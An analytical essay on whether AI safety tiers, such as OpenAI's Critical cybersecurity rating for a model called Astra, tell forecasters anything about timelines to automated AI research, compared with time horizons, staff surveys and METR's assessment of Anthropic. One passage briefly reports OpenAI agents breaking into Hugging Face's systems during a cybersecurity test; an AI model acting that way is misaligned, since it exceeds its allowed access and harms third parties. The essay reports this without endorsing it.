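Irregular is an outside security company. OpenAI's own experts also asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and it succeeded against both while they supervised without offering ideas. The first browser attack took 29 hours and worked on a version that turned out to lack some of the normal protections. Astra then adapted it to the official release in another 12 hours.

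A forecaster who had read all this would still not have been certain that Astra was Critical. One way to meet the threshold is to find and exploit flaws of every severity in "many" well-protected critical systems without human help, but OpenAI's experts described two targets. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Another company could have rated Astra High on the same results. The label therefore showed how OpenAI weighed the mixed evidence, which may have included details it withheld to protect systems that were still vulnerable.

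This matters to people who defend computer networks, but much less to people who forecast automated research. The same card placed Astra below High for self-improvement. Even if the label had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 after accounting for all the published evidence, which seems generous, it would raise a 50% forecast only to 52%. When OpenAI released the model two days later, it repeated the designation in its safety overview, and the repetition had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

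The label was more useful before OpenAI published test results. OpenAI's first notice, on 7 August, mentioned significant advances in agentic coding (programming that a model carries out over many steps with tools) but gave no scores. For the next 25 days, the notice was some of the best public evidence that a much stronger coding model existed, and a forecaster could reasonably have given it a likelihood ratio well above 1. On 1 September, OpenAI published the finding and the first batch of test results. Anyone who had updated in August then had to replace that guess with the results, not add a second update to it.

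The September card also contained a measurement that forecasters could use directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra's 50% horizon for mathematics problems solved without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. That is about three doublings between models released eight weeks apart. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before, which would inflate the figure. Even so, the measurement is more relevant to forecasters than the Critical designation in the headline.

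A designation can also change the timeline it is meant to help predict. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and held back some large training runs for future versions until 28 August. It's hard to say how much of this delay the rating caused, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Although the evidence for a Critical rating suggests faster progress, the safeguards that come with the rating may slow the next model.

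### Similar horizons, different tiers

Safety tiers do not simply repeat what task horizons show. Among three models from 2025, those with longer horizons did not always have higher tiers.

| Model | Release | METR's 50% horizon | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | None at High |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | ASL-3, as a precaution |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | High in biology |

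The entry for o3 is an inference from OpenAI's later writing, which dates the company's first models designated High in biology and cybersecurity to after o3's release.

No single cut-off in minutes reproduces these decisions. Opus 4 got a designation with a time horizon of 101 minutes and o3, at 121 minutes, did not, so any cut-off low enough to include Opus 4 would also include o3. The difference between them is too small to rely on, since METR's interval for Opus 4 runs from 1 to 2.8 hours. It is safer to say that the two models had about the same horizon and only one got a designation.

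The mismatch shows that nobody could have worked out the tiers from the time horizons, so the strictest version of the redundancy argument is wrong. But that doesn't make the tiers useful for forecasting timelines. ASL-3 was a precaution about weapons, and the two companies had set different thresholds, so Opus 4 and o3 could have received different designations even if neither was closer than the other to automating research.

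Later events support this reading. Eleven weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI released GPT-5, whose horizon on software tasks was more than twice as long. A forecaster who inferred from ASL-3 that Anthropic was ahead in general ability would have expected it to lead in software too. Three models can't establish a general rule, but they show that a tier is a poor substitute for a missing horizon estimate.

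### What forecasters use

Forecasters who publish their reasoning rely mainly on measurements, and the model that most changed their forecasts in early 2026 was released without a new safety tier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February under its existing protections. In March, Cotra raised a January forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100 hours. One reason was Opus 4.6's results on METR's tasks. The other was that agents had built some well-specified projects outside METR's suite, such as a web browser and a C compiler, that would have taken a person weeks or months. That spring, AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier for similar reasons.

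The horizon is an awkward input, though. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with eight parameters and criticises the AI Futures Model, which has 33, for being too sensitive to the horizon. One of the 33 sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, and changing it could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

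In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate that date, based on the revenue of the leading AI company and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The group assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were 2 for today's uplift (u), 20 for the uplift an Automated Coder would give (U), and five months for the doubling time. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of about May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys after a correction, the date would be about November 2027.

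These surveys show how private information can reach a forecast without a designation, but they are unreliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold gain across all of the employees' work would be a reason for radically shorter timelines, but is very unlikely. Kokotajlo also discounted the figures, so he used an uplift of 2 instead of 4.

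By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues had enough evidence of acceleration to try several more methods. They forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive, meaning when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
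| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI software | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

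None of the methods takes a safety tier as an input. Several use the same reports from Anthropic, so the six dates are not independent. The forecasters considered the dates together and all concluded that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, giving a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters named METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest reason for the change.

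Forecasts made after designations offer another check. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later over the course of 2025, the year Anthropic activated ASL-3. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) appeared thirteen days after the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology. It argued from the horizon's doubling time, which had been about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 in 2024. Progress was therefore somewhat faster than before, but well short of the jump to eight-hour tasks that had seemed possible. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, made just over a week after OpenAI's first notice about Astra, moved only slightly earlier, and the group's reasons did not include the notice.

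The sample is small, and the forecasters know one another and share data. The August update was already late when OpenAI published its notice, so the group may not have had time to consider it. Forecasters could also be wrong to ignore designations. An announcement might influence their general impression of progress without appearing in a list of reasons. But the forecasters used sources as rough as staff surveys and revenue, so if designations contained much information about timelines, at least one of these updates should have mentioned them.

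AI Futures Project has another reason to leave designations out. Since August, it has assumed in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes any delay from stronger safeguards. Someone who wants to predict the actual date would have to add that delay.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders learned much more about Anthropic's private evidence from METR than from any safety tier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

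The main estimate, from Anthropic's internal capability index, is that the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

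This part of the assessment is itself a capability trend. A forecaster who had already noticed Claude models improving faster on public indices should not treat the whole 1.9 figure as new information. Most of the new information is METR's conclusion that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Forecasters can't infer this from public scores, because more computing power or staff could produce the same rise.

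Readers can't check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. As with a designation, the public gets a judgement and has to trust the people who made it. But METR doesn't sell the AI model, and it disclosed where redactions affected its findings. It also gave a number with a range, so forecasters can use the number in their forecasts and widen the range if they trust METR less.

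Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research show the difference between a number and a threshold. In August, the company told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

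"Below 2" and "1.97" are both accurate, but they should have affected a forecast differently. The AI Futures Model gave even a 1.7-fold speed-up by November very little chance. Someone using it in August would already have been almost certain that the figure was below 2, so a statement to that effect gave them no reason to change their forecast, whereas a figure of 1.97 would have shocked them.

The gap looks even larger after converting it into researchers' time, as Cotra did for METR's estimate. Suppose computing power and better software normally contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to go s times as fast, software has to improve 2s − 1 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their labour is only one input to better software. In Cotra's simple model, labour has to speed up by the square of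 the software figure:

labour speed-up = (2s − 1)²

An s "below 2" could be 1.3, which means researchers are working about 2.6 times as fast, or 1.97, which means they are working 8.6 times as fast. The formula assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration, and it becomes less reliable as easy discoveries run out. Cotra allows for these problems with a rough range of 4 to 9 for a doubling of progress, and guesses that the current figure may be about 10, because keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

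In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because that conclusion relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A forecaster who had lowered their estimate in August because Anthropic was below the threshold would have had to reverse at least part of the change.

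The assessment led forecasters to revise their published forecasts within days. Besides the AI Futures Project update, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had persuaded many people to shorten their timelines. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) However, the work took nearly 28 person-weeks at one company, so METR is unlikely to repeat it for every model. It also depended on Anthropic's willingness to let outsiders in.

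Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Of the designations and similar decisions discussed here, this one has the strongest case for a ratio above 1, because it concerns AI research directly and the people who made it had seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. If METR had misread that evidence, Anthropic would have been less likely to agree that it had met the threshold. The update should still be small for anyone who had already accepted METR's estimate. Anthropic gave no figure of its own, and its policy counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen, so the decision may partly be a forecast too.
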